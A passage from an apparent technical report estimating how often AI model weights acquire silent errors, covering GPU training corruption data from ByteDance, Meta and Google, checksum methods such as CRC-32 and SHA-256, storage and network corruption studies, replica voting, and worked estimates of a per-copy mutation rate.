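AEGIS ran in ByteDance's own training jobs, on around 10,000 GPUs at a time, for a total of 35 million GPU-hours. It found 18 incidents of silent corruption on 13 faulty GPUs and slowed training by 0.86%. The duplicated calculations revealed 12 of the incidents, and the checks based on sums the other six. Only three of the 18 caused a visible failure, such as a loss value of NaN.

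Lei and colleagues attributed all 18 to lasting faults because the errors came back on the same GPUs. The time between errors ranged from seconds to days. One GPU passed every test after a reboot, but the error returned a month later.

The absence of errors from particle strikes is a little surprising. The beam test of Google's TPU implied 90 to 120 silent errors per billion chip-hours from neutrons at sea level, which would be three or four in 35 million hours. GPUs may be less sensitive than that chip, or AEGIS may have missed these errors. Either way, particle strikes seem to cause fewer silent errors in training than defective chips do.

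In one incident, a single bit flipped in a value that a GPU had saved in memory for later use, and the memory's error correction neither repaired nor reported it. The earlier estimate for H100 memory, one silent error in 330 years for a trillion weights, equals one per 30 million GPU-hours, so one case in 35 million GPU-hours is about as expected. The agreement may be luck, because the estimate assumed that several bits had flipped together. Error correction should always repair a single flipped bit, so in this case the correction itself probably failed.

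The true number of incidents was probably higher than 18, because ByteDance applied the sum checks to only a sample of the calculations. This kept the slowdown below 1%, compared with about 2% in tests that checked all matrix products. The engineers also looked for missed errors by occasionally repeating whole training tasks and by investigating crashes. They found one more faulty GPU, whose error was in a part of the model that AEGIS did not check. That is weak evidence that AEGIS missed little, since crashes reveal only the most obvious errors and a repeated task may not trigger a rare one. AEGIS also issued six warnings in a month about another GPU, but offline tests found no fault in it.

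### Defects that standard tests miss

In a separate study at ByteDance, Zheng and colleagues examined 23 defective GPUs from the company's training clusters. Their diagnostic system, SDCHunter, repeats the training work that first raised suspicion, with the same model, data and order of operations, and compares the results with those of healthy GPUs. It has found 40 defective GPUs in production, some of which may also be among the 13 that AEGIS found. The study does not give the number of GPU-hours over which the 40 were found, so a rate cannot be calculated from it.

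Some of the defective GPUs gave a wrong result every time the engineers repeated the work, and others did so in only one in 100 million repeats (10⁻⁶%). At one repeat per second, a GPU of the second kind would average about one error every three years.

Standard tests missed more than 60% of the defective GPUs. The hardware diagnostic tools found 30% of them, and a popular stress test, GPU-Burn, found 20%. Lei and colleagues compared tests on eight machines known to be faulty. The vendor's tests took hours and found two, while AEGIS found all eight within ten training runs on each. Some GPUs make mistakes only with certain operations or ranges of numbers, which a general test may never use. According to *LLM-PRISM* (2026), training also works the hardware so hard that it can activate defects that the manufacturer's stress tests would miss.

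Measuring a defective GPU can change how often it fails. When Zheng and colleagues added code to record intermediate results, the error rates of two GPUs fell. Ma and colleagues found that a machine that produced wrong gradients at every step in one experiment made errors only rarely in another, which repeatedly paused it to compare results. Error rates measured on closely monitored machines may therefore be too low.

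Many of the defects appeared late. Tests before deployment found 25% of the defective GPUs, another 25% showed errors within two months, 10% within six months, and 40% only after around a year. Once errors started, they usually became more frequent. The vendor suspects that repeated heavy use gradually changes the circuits' electrical resistance. Temperature readings predicted the defects no better than counts of memory errors did.

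Because of these late failures, the rate of incidents may not fall as operators remove bad GPUs. AEGIS found 13 incidents in the first half of its deployment and five in the second, and Lei and colleagues attribute the drop to the removal of faulty GPUs. Chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven about one time in ten. Also, 10,000 GPUs running continuously would complete 35 million GPU-hours in 146 days, so the study may have ended before most of the late defects appeared.

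Zheng and colleagues also tested four GPUs that made errors in matrix multiplication. All four gave correct results with 16-bit numbers, the usual format for multiplication in training, but wrong results in 32-bit or 64-bit formats. Such GPUs could still write errors into the weights, because training software often uses 32-bit numbers to add up gradients and to store the weights while it updates them.

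### How many wrong values an incident contains

AEGIS found an average of 1.4 incidents per faulty GPU, but this number is low largely because engineers removed each GPU soon after detecting that it was faulty. The count therefore mostly reflects how often new defective GPUs turn up in a training job, and is a poor measure of how many errors each one makes.

Lei and colleagues do give an error rate for one faulty GPU, 2 × 10⁻⁹, but they do not say what it is a rate of. They repeated one matrix multiplication about 920,000 times and saw three distinct wrong outcomes: a value near zero, a large value with the wrong sign, and infinity. If each outcome occurred once, the rate per multiplication would be

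3 / 920,000 ≈ 3.3 × 10⁻⁶,

more than 1,600 times the published figure. The denominator may instead be the number of values computed, since each multiplication produces a whole matrix of them. And each kind of wrong outcome may have occurred many times. In another case in the same study, the result had 768 × 2,048 values, or about 1.6 million. At 2 × 10⁻⁹ per value, 920,000 multiplications of that size would produce about 2,900 wrong values, or one in every 320 multiplications. The two readings differ by a factor of about 1,000 in errors per multiplication, so an estimator should leave this figure out.

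To study the errors themselves, Tung, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Anatomy of Silent Data Corruption*, ran more than three million hours of simulation at NVIDIA. They simulated part of a data-center GPU down to its logic gates, fixed one point in the circuit at 0 or 1, and ran small programs on it. About 25,000 cases ended in silent corruption, producing about 600 million wrong values, or an average of 24,000 per case. Faults in the circuits that schedule work were the most damaging, often corrupting between 20% and 75% of the output of the affected processing block.

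Only 1.01% of the wrong values were NaN or infinity, which software detects most easily. About half were zeros. These are probably overrepresented, because the memory for the results initially contained zeros, which remained when a fault prevented a calculation. In real training, that memory might contain old results instead. The rest were ordinary numbers with flipped bits. Fewer than 40% of these had a single flipped bit, and flips were least common in the exponent, where they do the most harm. A permanently stuck point in the circuit causes errors more regularly than many of ByteDance's defective GPUs did, so 24,000 wrong values per case may not be typical of real incidents.

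Ma and colleagues measured real errors on 15 servers that had failed a cloud company's tests for silent corruption. They paired each one with a healthy server, trained identical models on both, and compared the results after each main part of the calculation. Three of the 15 made no errors in this experiment. Among the servers that made errors in one part of the model, the share of wrong values there ranged from 6.5 in 100 billion to 2.9%, a factor of about 450 million. The errors changed the overall gradient by at most 5.1% of its size in any step.

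### Incidents per GPU-hour

AEGIS's 18 incidents in 35 million GPU-hours come to 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour. For comparison, Meta recorded 419 unexpected interruptions during 54 days of Llama 3 training and attributed six of them to silent data corruption. With 16,384 GPUs, the number of GPU-hours was

54 × 24 × 16,384 ≈ 21.2 million,

which gives 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ per GPU-hour.

| Training | Incidents | GPU-hours | Incidents per GPU-hour | Expected interval on 10,000 GPUs |
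|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByteDance, all incidents found by AEGIS | 18 | 35 million | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ | 8 days |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 35 million | 0.9 × 10⁻⁷ | 49 days |
| Llama 3, interruptions | 6 | 21.2 million | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ | 15 days |

*Gemini* (2023) reports that silent data corruption could be expected to affect the training of Google's Gemini models "every week or two". Google did not publish the number of chips, so nobody can calculate a rate per chip-hour, and the chips were TPUs rather than GPUs. Google's figure is still consistent with the rates of 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ and 2.8 × 10⁻⁷, which would give an incident that often on a cluster of between about 6,000 and 21,000 chips, a plausible size.

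The ByteDance and Meta rates differ by less than a factor of two, even though the companies run different clusters. This suggests that the order of magnitude is right for the incidents that operators notice. On 10,000 GPUs, they notice one every week or two.

These counts do not show how often silent corruption occurs, because each company could count only the incidents it noticed, and they looked in different ways. AEGIS checked calculations directly, while Meta's count includes only incidents that interrupted the run. Meta's rate of visible failures was more than three times ByteDance's. If Meta's six incidents were only a sixth of the total, as visible failures were at ByteDance, the Llama 3 run had about 36 incidents, or 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ per GPU-hour. Meta classes silent data corruption as a suspected rather than confirmed hardware problem, so some of the six may have had another cause.

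The counts are also small. If incidents occur independently, a count of six is consistent with an average between about two and 13, which puts Meta's rate between about 1 × 10⁻⁷ and 6 × 10⁻⁷. The real uncertainty is greater because one faulty GPU can cause several incidents.

Google's later figures are for corrupted training steps instead. *Gemini* had described ways to find faulty hardware by repeating calculations, and *Gemini 2.5* (2025) describes a faster method, in which the software immediately repeats any step with suspicious measurements. It repeated 0.25% of steps, and hardware corruption proved to be the cause in 6% of those cases. Corruption therefore affected 0.0025 × 0.06 = 0.00015 of all steps, or one in about 6,700. Converting this into a rate per chip-hour requires the length of a step and the number of chips in use. Suppose a step took 10 seconds (an invented figure) on two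 of Google's groups of 8,960 chips. One step would be corrupted every 18.5 hours, or 3 × 10⁻⁶ per chip-hour, about six times ByteDance's rate. But a single faulty chip can corrupt several steps before the software removes it, so the number of incidents would be lower.

### Which incidents leave a mutation

An incident leaves a mutation only if the wrong values affect the final weights. If engineers notice the error in time, they can remove the faulty GPU, return to a checkpoint saved before the error, and repeat the lost steps on healthy hardware. The run then continues as if the error had never happened. In the formula for U, r is the rate of incidents per GPU-hour, h is the number of GPU-hours, and c is the share of incidents whose effects engineers completely undo this way.

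Returning to the latest checkpoint doesn't always work. Zheng and colleagues describe ten runs that started from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. In six of them the loss suddenly rose, at a different step each time, because a defective GPU was still in use. The checkpoint itself may also contain earlier errors. If a defective GPU has a 1% chance per step of visibly disturbing the loss, the first sign appears after about 100 steps on average, when about one checkpoint may contain errors. If the chance is 0.01%, the first sign takes about 10,000 steps, and by then ten or more checkpoints may be affected.

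Many errors never visibly disturb the loss. When Ma and colleagues trained models from scratch on faulty servers, the loss curves looked the same as on healthy ones, but the weights steadily drifted away from those trained on healthy servers. On one server the weights stayed identical for about 450 steps and then quickly began to differ. The weights drifted at a similar rate on most of the faulty servers, although some made far more errors than others. A small error seems to be enough to send training along a different path, after which even correct calculations produce different weights.

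In *TrainSDC*, Xia, Xu and colleagues (2026) flipped bits while training two small models to compare the effects of errors in different parts of the calculation. Many errors made the loss jump but did little lasting harm, because later training steps mostly undid their effect. Errors in the calculations that determine which earlier words the model attends to barely changed the loss at first but had the largest effect on it by the end of training. Software that looks only for sudden jumps in the loss is therefore likely to miss some of the errors with the most lasting effects.

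In a test on a model with about a billion weights, Xia and colleagues corrupted ten values at almost every one of the last 800 or so training steps. The final weights differed from those of a clean run by 0.69% overall, and the two models predicted different next words 5.8% of the time. These errors were far more frequent than real ones. Each corrupted value also had four random bits flipped, which affects the exponent more often than the errors in NVIDIA's simulation did. The experiment is therefore better for comparing kinds of error than for predicting how much damage real errors do.

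Bit flips in gradients are especially dangerous because most gradients are small. In bfloat16, the top exponent bit is 0 for any number below 2, so a flip there makes a small gradient enormous. Xia and colleagues reduced this risk by multiplying the loss, and therefore every gradient, by 32,768, then dividing the gradients by the same number just before the update. A gradient of 0.001 becomes about 33, whose top exponent bit is 1. Flipping that bit shrinks the gradient almost to zero, which does much less harm to an average over many replicas than one enormous value would.

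*Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training* (Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao, 2026) proposes checking for harmful changes to the weights and repeating the latest step when one appears. Xia and colleagues tested this method on errors they introduced themselves. It kept training on course when each burst corrupted 100,000 values, enough to make the run fail without it. When each burst corrupted ten values, it only reduced the change in the final weights from 0.69% to 0.51%. Like the loss, the method is better at revealing large errors than small ones.

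Repeating a random sample of the work can detect errors of any size. Ma and colleagues suggest adding a replica that repeats another replica's work, chosen at random at each step, and compares the gradients. This would soon expose a GPU that makes errors constantly. But in a run with 1,000 replicas, it would catch a GPU that makes one error in 10,000 steps only about once in 10 million steps.

No operator has published c, but AEGIS's results allow a rough range. At ByteDance's rates, a run the size of the 54-day Llama 3 period, with 21.2 million GPU-hours, would have about 11 incidents of the kind AEGIS counted 18 of. If engineers noticed only the three visible failures among those 18 and completely undid their effects, c would be 3/18, and errors from about nine of the run's 11 incidents would remain in the weights. The chance that no errors remained would be about one in 10,000.

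For the low estimate, suppose engineers used AEGIS and returned to a clean checkpoint after every incident it found. Including the extra faulty GPU that other searches found, there were 19 known incidents, so c would be 18/19. The expected number left in the weights would be

(19 / 35,000,000) × 21,200,000 × (1 / 19) ≈ 0.6,

and the chance of at least one would be 45%. This is probably too low, because it leaves out incidents that nobody found. Also, a GPU may have made errors that escaped AEGIS's partial checks before the one that exposed it, so the checkpoint to which engineers returned may not always have been clean.

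A flipped bit in a stored checkpoint changes one weight, but a single undetected error early in training may change almost all of them, so we can't tell how many weights changed from the number of incidents that affected them. One wrong update makes the gradients at the next step slightly different, and the difference can spread through the weights over many steps.

Such widespread changes can still have little effect on the model's quality. Ma and colleagues used healthy and faulty servers to fine-tune a model with 7 billion weights to answer multiple-choice questions. On one set of questions, most models from servers that made errors disagreed with the healthy server's model on about 5% of answers but were about as accurate. Changing only the order of the training data on a healthy server changed 6.7% of answers. However, one faulty server made an error near the end of fine-tuning that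 caused the loss to rise suddenly, and its model got every question wrong.

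## Checking copies: what checksums catch and what they miss

Once training ends, the contents of the checkpoint should never change, and every faithful copy has exactly the same bits. This makes copying much easier to check than arithmetic. Software compares a checksum of the original file with a checksum of the copy. If they match, the copy is almost certainly identical to the data used to compute the first checksum, although those data may already have been wrong.

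### Parity, CRC-32 and SHA-256

The simplest check is a parity bit, which is used in some computer memory. It misses any even number of flipped bits, so a random change has a one in two chance of going undetected.

A cyclic redundancy check (CRC) treats the data as one long binary number, divides it by a fixed number and keeps the remainder. The division has no carrying or borrowing. Subtracting the divisor just means flipping every bit that lines up with a 1 in it. In a toy version with the divisor 1011, the remainder has three bits. To protect the data 1101, the software appends three zeros and subtracts the divisor repeatedly, each time lining it up with the leftmost 1 that is left:

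1101000 → 0110000 → 0011100 → 0001010 → 0000001.

The remainder is 001, so the stored word is 1101001, which the divisor divides exactly. A changed word passes the check only if the pattern of flipped bits is also a multiple of the divisor. For example, the word still passes if the fourth, sixth and seventh bits flip, because that pattern, 0001011, is the divisor itself. No pattern that fits within three neighboring bits is a multiple of 1011, so the toy code catches all of those.

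CRC-32 works the same way with a 33-bit divisor and a 32-bit remainder. It catches every change that fits within 32 consecutive bits, including any single flipped bit. About one in 2³² (4.3 billion) random changes spread over more bits than that goes undetected.

SHA-256 is a cryptographic hash. It scrambles the data, 64 bytes at a time, into a 256-bit number, and changing one bit of the data changes about half the bits of the result. Unlike CRC-32, it isn't guaranteed to catch short error patterns, but a random change passes with a probability of 2⁻²⁵⁶, or about 10⁻⁷⁷. Its main advantage is against tampering, because nobody knows how to construct a different file with the same SHA-256 hash, which is easy to do with CRC-32. *Ensuring Data Integrity in Storage*, a survey of such methods, notes that cryptographic hashes can detect even malicious forgery. Deliberate changes don't count as mutations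 here, so this advantage hardly matters for estimating U.

### From the training cluster to GPU memory

Different hardware and software check a checkpoint at each stage of its journey.

| Stage | Usual check | What computes it |
|---|---|---|
| Writing the file | Hash of the whole file | Software on the machine that writes it |
| Storage | Checksum for each block of data | The storage system, on every read and during scrubs |
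| Network | CRC-32 and TCP checksum for each packet | Network cards, switches and the two computers |
| Network | Checksum for each file | Transfer software at both ends |
| Loading | Hash of the file, if the operator asks for one | A CPU in the serving machine |
| Use | Error-correcting code for each memory word | The memory hardware |

When training software writes a checkpoint, the operating system usually keeps the data in main memory for a while before sending them to disk. A program can call a function named fsync to force the write immediately. Borrill describes several Linux file systems that mark the data as safely stored even when fsync fails, and on which calling fsync again doesn't necessarily repeat the failed write. On two of these systems the new data stay in memory, so a program that reads the file back to check its hash gets the right weights from memory while the disk holds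 something else.

File transfers have the same weakness. Arslan showed that when a file is small, the receiving server may compute its checksum from the copy still in memory and so miss errors made while writing to disk. A reliable check has to clear the file from memory and read it back from disk, which adds an extra pass over the data. A checkpoint larger than the server's memory is less exposed to this problem because it can't all stay in memory.

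In storage, the system compares each block with its checksum on every read, and scrubs do the same for blocks that nobody has requested. Archives also check whole files. Kaczmirek and Bischof (2024) describe a procedure for a data archive in which staff repeat SHA-256 checks on stored files and only a few people have permission to change them. Staff don't run the checks on a day when they have changed the storage, which reduces the risk of human error. According to DuraCloud's *Checksum Verification*, Amazon's S3 cloud storage rejects an upload if the checksum it computes doesn't match, and it guarantees integrity only once the upload has succeeded.

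On the network, Ethernet hardware attaches a CRC-32 to each packet. Switches along the route recompute it, so a packet damaged inside a switch leaves with a CRC that matches the damaged contents. TCP, which carries most file transfers, adds a checksum that can catch this damage because only the sender and receiver compute it, but it has just 16 bits, so one random change in 65,536 passes. *How both TCP and Ethernet checksums fail* (Jones, 2015) describes a case at Twitter in which a faulty switch and an operating system bug together let corrupt data into a cache. Engineers replaced the switch, but the errors continued until the cache was cleared.

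Transfer software therefore checks whole files as well. *Fast End-to-End Integrity Verification for High-Speed File Transfers* (2018) describes the usual method, in which the sender and receiver each compute a checksum, exchange the results, and restart the transfer if they differ. This takes a long time for large files. *Globus service enhancements for exascale applications and facilities*, a study of a transfer service for scientific data, reports that splitting a file into chunks speeds up both the transfer and the check. AWS's DataSync verifies data at the end of a transfer by default, according to AWS's *Troubleshooting data verification issues* (2025). Google's transfer service compares the received data with the source's checksum if the source supplies one, according to Google Cloud's *Data integrity*.

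At the last stage, serving software reads the file and moves the weights to the GPUs. An operator can hash the file first, but once the software has fused or quantized the weights, their bits no longer match the file's hash.

### Corruption in storage and on networks

The best-known measurements of silent corruption date from 2007, when CERN, the particle physics laboratory near Geneva, checked its own data center. StorageMojo's *CERN's data corruption research* (2007) summarizes the results from a paper by Bernd Panzer-Steindel. Every two hours for five weeks, a program wrote a 2-gigabyte file on each of more than 3,000 machines and read it back. It found 500 errors on 100 machines. If every machine completed every round, the program wrote about 2.5 petabytes, so there was about one error per 5 terabytes.

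CERN also checked 33,700 files of real data, totaling 8.7 terabytes, and found that 22 were corrupt, or about one in 1,500. A checkpoint of a trillion 8-bit weights takes up one terabyte, so at the same rate per terabyte it would have had two or three damaged places. But 80% of the errors in the write test came from a firmware bug involving one make of disk and one make of controller. CERN fixed the bug by updating 3,000 drives. Errors from such a bug are not mutations by the definition used here, although the same checksums catch them.

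A larger study, *An Analysis of Data Corruption in the Storage Stack* (Bairavasundaram, Goodson and colleagues, 2008), examined 41 months of records from 1.53 million disks in NetApp storage systems. It found about 400,000 blocks whose contents didn't match their checksums, although the disks had reported no error. Only 3,855 disks had any mismatches. Those disks had an average of 104 each and a median of 3, and one had 33,000. Dividing 400,000 by the total number of disks therefore gives a rate about 100 times the share of disks affected. Logged memory errors can mislead in the same way.

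Each year, 0.466% of the cheaper "nearline" disks and 0.042% of the "enterprise" disks developed a mismatch. For a checkpoint that filled one nearline disk, the raw rate is

0.00466 / 8,760 ≈ 5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour.

The disk figure is close to the earlier estimate of silent errors in GPU memory, 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ per hour for a trillion weights. But the memory estimate counts errors that escaped the error-correcting code, while the disk figure counts errors that the checksums caught. The disk figure also includes firmware bugs, and today's disks may behave differently.

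On a network, one faulty part can corrupt a large share of the traffic. In the email discussion *What should e2e protocols know about lower layers?*, Stone (2001) quotes his coauthor Craig Partridge, who recalled from their research on TCP errors that some computers had corrupted about one packet in 100. A faulty network adapter damaged the data after the computer had computed the TCP checksum and before the adapter computed the CRC, so the CRC matched the damaged packet and only the TCP checksum could reveal the error. A one-terabyte checkpoint needs about 685 million ordinary packets. With such an adapter, nearly 7 million would be wrong, and if the changes were random, about 100 of them would pass the 16-bit check. A checksum of the whole file would reveal the damage, but every new attempt would fail too until somebody replaced the adapter.

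Newer reports from cloud operators describe their defenses in detail but are vaguer about error rates. *Detection and Prevention of Silent Data Corruption in an Exabyte-scale Database System* (Bacon, 2022) reports that Google's Spanner database detects or prevents silent corruption from hardware several times a week. Spanner handled over a billion queries per second, or about 600 trillion a week, which gives roughly one event per 100 trillion queries. This can't be converted into a rate per copied file, because a query may touch a few bytes or a great many. *Managing Data Corruption in the Cloud* (Liles, 2024) describes how the database company MongoDB monitors checksum failures across petabytes of data on rented hardware that its engineers have little access to.

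### What gets past a checksum by chance

Suppose that hardware corrupts one checkpoint transfer in 1,000, somewhat more often than CERN's files, and that the receiver checks each file with CRC-32. The chance that a copy arrives with an undetected error is

0.001 × 2⁻³² ≈ 2 × 10⁻¹³,

or one in about 4 trillion copies. With SHA-256 it is about 10⁻⁸⁰. At the estimated rate of silent errors in GPU memory, the weights run a risk of 2 × 10⁻¹³ in about two thousandths of a second of use. An operator who replaced CRC-32 with SHA-256 would therefore gain almost nothing against accidental errors.

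The share of copies checked matters far more. If one copy in a million skips the check, for example because of a hastily written script, the average chance of an undetected error rises to about 10⁻⁹, more than 4,000 times what it would be if every copy were checked. In the formula for U, the share of errors caught, c, is 1 − 2⁻³² only for errors that occur between the two computations of the checksum. For errors before the first computation or after the second, c is zero unless something else catches them.

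### Checksums that match the wrong data

Like a memory code, a checksum can't reveal errors that a processor made before computing it. Wang and colleagues give this as a main reason why standard checks often fail against defective processors. The same limit applies to a sentence in an agent's notes that was garbled before the checksum was computed. Google's *Silent Data Corruption*, a guide for cloud customers, points out that a network processor can also damage data before it computes the hardware checksum. Google recommends computing a checksum in software at the source and verifying it at the destination.

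Checksums computed late have a similar weakness. The National Library of Norway (2024) had stored many old files without checksums, and computed them while moving the files to a new system. Such a checksum can reveal any change after the move, but it can't show whether the file had already changed in the old system.

A checksum stored beside its block can also miss a lost write, in which a disk reports that it has written the block but leaves the previous contents in place. The old block still matches the old checksum. NetApp's systems caught lost writes by also recording which file and position each block belonged to. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found these errors, along with some misplaced writes, on 365 disks, about one for every eleven disks with a checksum mismatch. For a checkpoint, a hash of the whole file stored elsewhere also catches lost writes, provided the software computed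 it from the weights in memory and not from the file on disk.

A repair can make wrong data look right. Many storage systems keep a parity block, from which they can rebuild any one missing block in a group. Scrubs of NetApp's disks sometimes found that the parity didn't match the data, although every block matched its own checksum. With only one parity block, the system couldn't identify which block was wrong, so it recomputed the parity from the data. If the cause was a lost write, recomputing the parity destroyed the evidence of the error and the means of undoing it. A second parity block would have made it possible to identify the bad block, but would have used more disk space.

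A storage program at Alibaba kept reporting that users' data didn't match their checksums. After weeks of debugging, engineers traced the problem to one processor that sometimes gave a wrong result for an instruction used to calculate checksums. In a second case, the mismatches were real. One part of a program placed data and a checksum in shared memory, and another part read an inconsistent version because of a defect in how the processor's cores share data.

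A miscalculated checksum usually causes a false alarm, since it could hide an error only if it happened to match the other checksum. At Alibaba, false alarms made programs repeat requests, and an operator who believes one may discard a good copy. A core that returned the same wrong value, such as zero, for every file would be more dangerous, because any file would pass if that core computed both checksums. CRC calculations make heavy use of vector instructions, one of the most error-prone kinds, so Google's advice to compute the checksums of replicas on different machines seems sound. The second machine has to read the whole file, which is little work for one checkpoint but a lot across a whole data center. CERN concluded that its extra checks would require twice the disk performance and perhaps 50% more processor capacity on its disk servers.

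Checksum failures also help engineers find defective processors. Bacon gives a simple model of how many corruptions a bad chip causes in the database before its removal:

n = K × (E / D) × (Q / H).

Before engineers remove a faulty chip, it silently corrupts a database's results KEQ/(DH) times on average. K is the number of detected errors that engineers need before they remove the chip. E is the share of the chip's faults that silently corrupt the database's results, and D is the share that some check detects. Q is the fraction of the chip's time spent running the database, and H is the fraction spent running any program that can detect errors. If K is 3, E is 0.1, D is 0.2 and Q equals H, the chip causes 1.5 silent corruptions. The chip's error rate doesn't affect this number, because a chip that errs ten times as often reaches the third detected error ten times as soon. The formula doesn't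 hold for chips that err so rarely that they are retired before reaching K detected errors.

The model gives a reason to doubt the high estimate for CPUs, in which a defective chip makes about 25,000 errors before it is removed. The errors would probably have exposed the defect much sooner, at least where programs check their data.

Quantizing a model or resharding it (dividing the same weights among a different number of files) produces new files, so the original hash no longer applies. The software normally computes new hashes from whatever the conversion produced, including any errors. Spanner's engineers aim never to leave data without a checksum, but Bacon concedes that many transformations make this impossible.

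Resharding is easy to check, since joining the pieces in their original order should reproduce the original hash. Quantization can't be checked this way because it discards information and can't be reversed. An operator can instead run the conversion on two machines and compare the hashes of the results. This doubles the computation, and it works only if the software rounds every number the same way on both machines. The extra computation is worthwhile for a released model that thousands of copies will use. Suppose the conversion takes one CPU-hour (an invented figure). Even the low estimate for defective CPUs, 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ errors an hour, is then about 1,000 times the chance that a corrupted transfer passes CRC-32 undetected, and the best single guess is about 350,000 times that chance.

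### Rechecking weights in memory

Serving software often loads the weights once and never checks them again, relying on the memory's error-correcting code to catch later errors. Spanner's engineers decided that such codes weren't enough, because a defective processor can compute a wrong address and write valid data to the wrong place. Their software periodically recomputes the checksums of data that stay in memory for a long time.

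The same method would work for weights. An H100 GPU can read its memory at about 3 terabytes per second, so one pass over 50 gigabytes of weights takes about 17 milliseconds. Even if computing the hash took 100 times as long as reading, an hourly check would use less than 0.05% of the GPU's time. When a check failed, the operator would reload the weights, so a mutation would last an hour at most instead of persisting until the next restart, perhaps weeks later. Reloading would not correct any answers or notes that the copy had saved in the meantime.

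Periodic hashing requires a correct reference hash. If the software computes that hash just after a faulty load, later checks will accept the faulty weights. Copies that use the same format and are split across GPUs in the same way should have identical weights on corresponding GPUs, so an operator with many copies can compare their hashes and look for any that differ. This uses almost no network traffic because each hash is only 32 bytes long.

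Reading every file in a very large archive is impractical. CERN's ALICE experiment has about 200 petabytes of data spread around the world, and Negru, Latchezar and colleagues describe a program that regularly checks random samples of its files instead. Sampling measures a corruption rate well. If one file in 1,500 were bad, a sample of 30,000 would contain about 20 bad files. But sampling misses damage in files outside the sample, so an operator who wants to be sure that a particular master checkpoint is clean has to check that file in full.

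### Repair by comparison and voting

A checksum can show that a file has changed, but restoring the file takes a clean copy or enough redundant data to rebuild one. In the NetApp study, systems found 8% of the mismatches while rebuilding the contents of a failed disk. That is a bad time to find one, because with single parity the rebuild needs every surviving block to be correct. Wang and colleagues point out that with erasure codes, which generalize parity to several missing blocks, a silent error in a surviving block will make the rebuilt block wrong too.

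If two copies differ and there is no trusted checksum, the operator can't tell which is right. With three copies, the operator can trust the majority. The Norwegian library kept three copies of each file, so even without an original checksum, two matching copies would be good evidence that a differing third was wrong. Spanner also keeps at least three replicas of most databases, in different data centers, and by default compares them once a week. If one replica disagrees with the rest, an operator destroys the affected part, and the system rebuilds it from the others.

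These audits use a lot of resources because they read every replica in full, and an error can go unnoticed for up to a week. The replicas store the same information in different physical layouts, so the audit compares their contents as of one chosen moment and never detects a wrong value that was overwritten before then. Checkpoints are simpler to audit because they don't change after saving and their copies should match bit for bit.

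Voting is very reliable when errors are independent. Suppose that each of three copies of a one-terabyte checkpoint has a 0.001 chance of containing one damaged 4-kilobyte block. The chance that at least two copies are damaged is

3 × 0.001² × 0.999 + 0.001³ ≈ 3 × 10⁻⁶.

Even then, the operator can vote block by block, and the vote fails only if two copies are damaged in the same block. The checkpoint has about 244 million blocks, so the chance of that is about 10⁻¹⁴.

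But if all three copies have the same error, they will agree on it. Suppose there is a one in a million chance that the file was already damaged when the operator made the three copies from it. That makes the vote about 80 million times more likely to return wrong weights, and adding more copies from the same file doesn't reduce this risk.

Hardware that the copies share can cause matching errors too. Bairavasundaram and colleagues found that mismatches on different disks in the same storage system were not independent, possibly because some of the disks shared a faulty adapter. On one disk model, many drives in separate systems had errors at the same block numbers. Three copies at the same positions on three such disks could all lose the same weights. The researchers recommend placing related blocks at different positions on each disk. Using different disk models and separate machines would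 also help, but it would make the system more complicated to run.

Voting can't remove errors made in training, because all the replicas in a run end up with the same wrong weight. An independent vote on the final weights would require at least two more complete training runs, each using the data and doing the arithmetic in exactly the same order as the first.

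## Adding up the rate per copy: worked examples

The five estimates below put the measured figures for memory, computation and copying into the formula for U. Several are needed because U depends heavily on how an operator runs and copies the model. All five assume a model with a trillion 8-bit weights, or 8 trillion bits, and a generation of 1,000 hours, about six weeks. A mutation counts if it is still present at the end of the generation, when someone copies the model or discards it.

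| Input | Best guess | Range | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw memory faults in a trillion weights | 0.0002 an hour | 0.00003 to 0.0002 | Transient faults in DDR4 (Beigi and colleagues) and all faults in the Perlmutter GPU logs |
| Silent errors that pass ECC in a trillion weights | 3.5 × 10⁻⁷ an hour | Ten times lower to ten times higher | Error logs of Delta's H100s |
| Wrong results from a CPU | 8 × 10⁻⁸ per CPU-hour | 2.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ to 0.0011 | Google (Mitra and colleagues) and Alibaba (Wang and colleagues) |
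| Copying errors that pass CRC-32 | 2 × 10⁻¹³ per copy | Proportional to the share of bad transfers | An assumed one bad transfer in 1,000 |
| Silent corruption in GPU work | 5.1 × 10⁻⁷ incidents per GPU-hour | 2.8 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.7 × 10⁻⁶ | ByteDance (Lei and colleagues) and Meta's Llama 3 run |

The best guess for raw memory faults is at the top of its range because it comes from GPU memory and includes lasting faults. Another input, the one hour a CPU spends fusing, rounding or rearranging the weights for each new copy, is invented. If the work took ten hours, the CPU term would be ten times as large.

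### Copies that only answer questions

Take first an operator whose memory has no error correction and who makes each copy from the GPU memory of the previous one. Every raw fault goes unrepaired, so the memory term is

0.0002 × 1,000 × (1 − 0) = 0.2.

The CPU adds 8 × 10⁻⁸ and copying adds 2 × 10⁻¹³, both negligible. With λ at 0.2, U is 1 − exp(−0.2), or 18%. If the estimator counted only transient faults in DDR4, λ would be 0.03 and U would be 3%. Dividing 0.2 by 8 trillion bits gives 2.5 × 10⁻¹⁴ mutations per bit per generation. Memory is the main source whichever values the estimator picks, since even the lowest memory figure is 27 times the highest CPU figure. A checksum on each transfer doesn't catch these memory errors, because it compares the new copy with the old one, including any bits that have already flipped.

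Error-correcting memory reduces the memory term to

3.5 × 10⁻⁷ × 1,000 = 0.00035,

nearly 600 times less, or about 4 × 10⁻¹⁷ per bit. Allowing a factor of ten either way for memory, and adding the highest CPU figure at the top, puts λ between 0.000035 and 0.005. Memory is still the largest term at the best guess, but the highest CPU figure is now three times as large as that guess.

The kind of memory also matters. With the least reliable of the three makes of DDR3 chip that Sridharan and colleagues studied on Cielo, faults that SECDED might miss would occur about 0.2 times per generation. If SECDED missed 29% of them, as it would for random error patterns, λ would be about 0.05. At their best, the codes that Sullivan and colleagues designed for GPU memory would reduce memory's contribution by five orders of magnitude compared with SECDED, to 3.5 × 10⁻⁹. The CPU would then be the main source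 of mutations even at the best guess.

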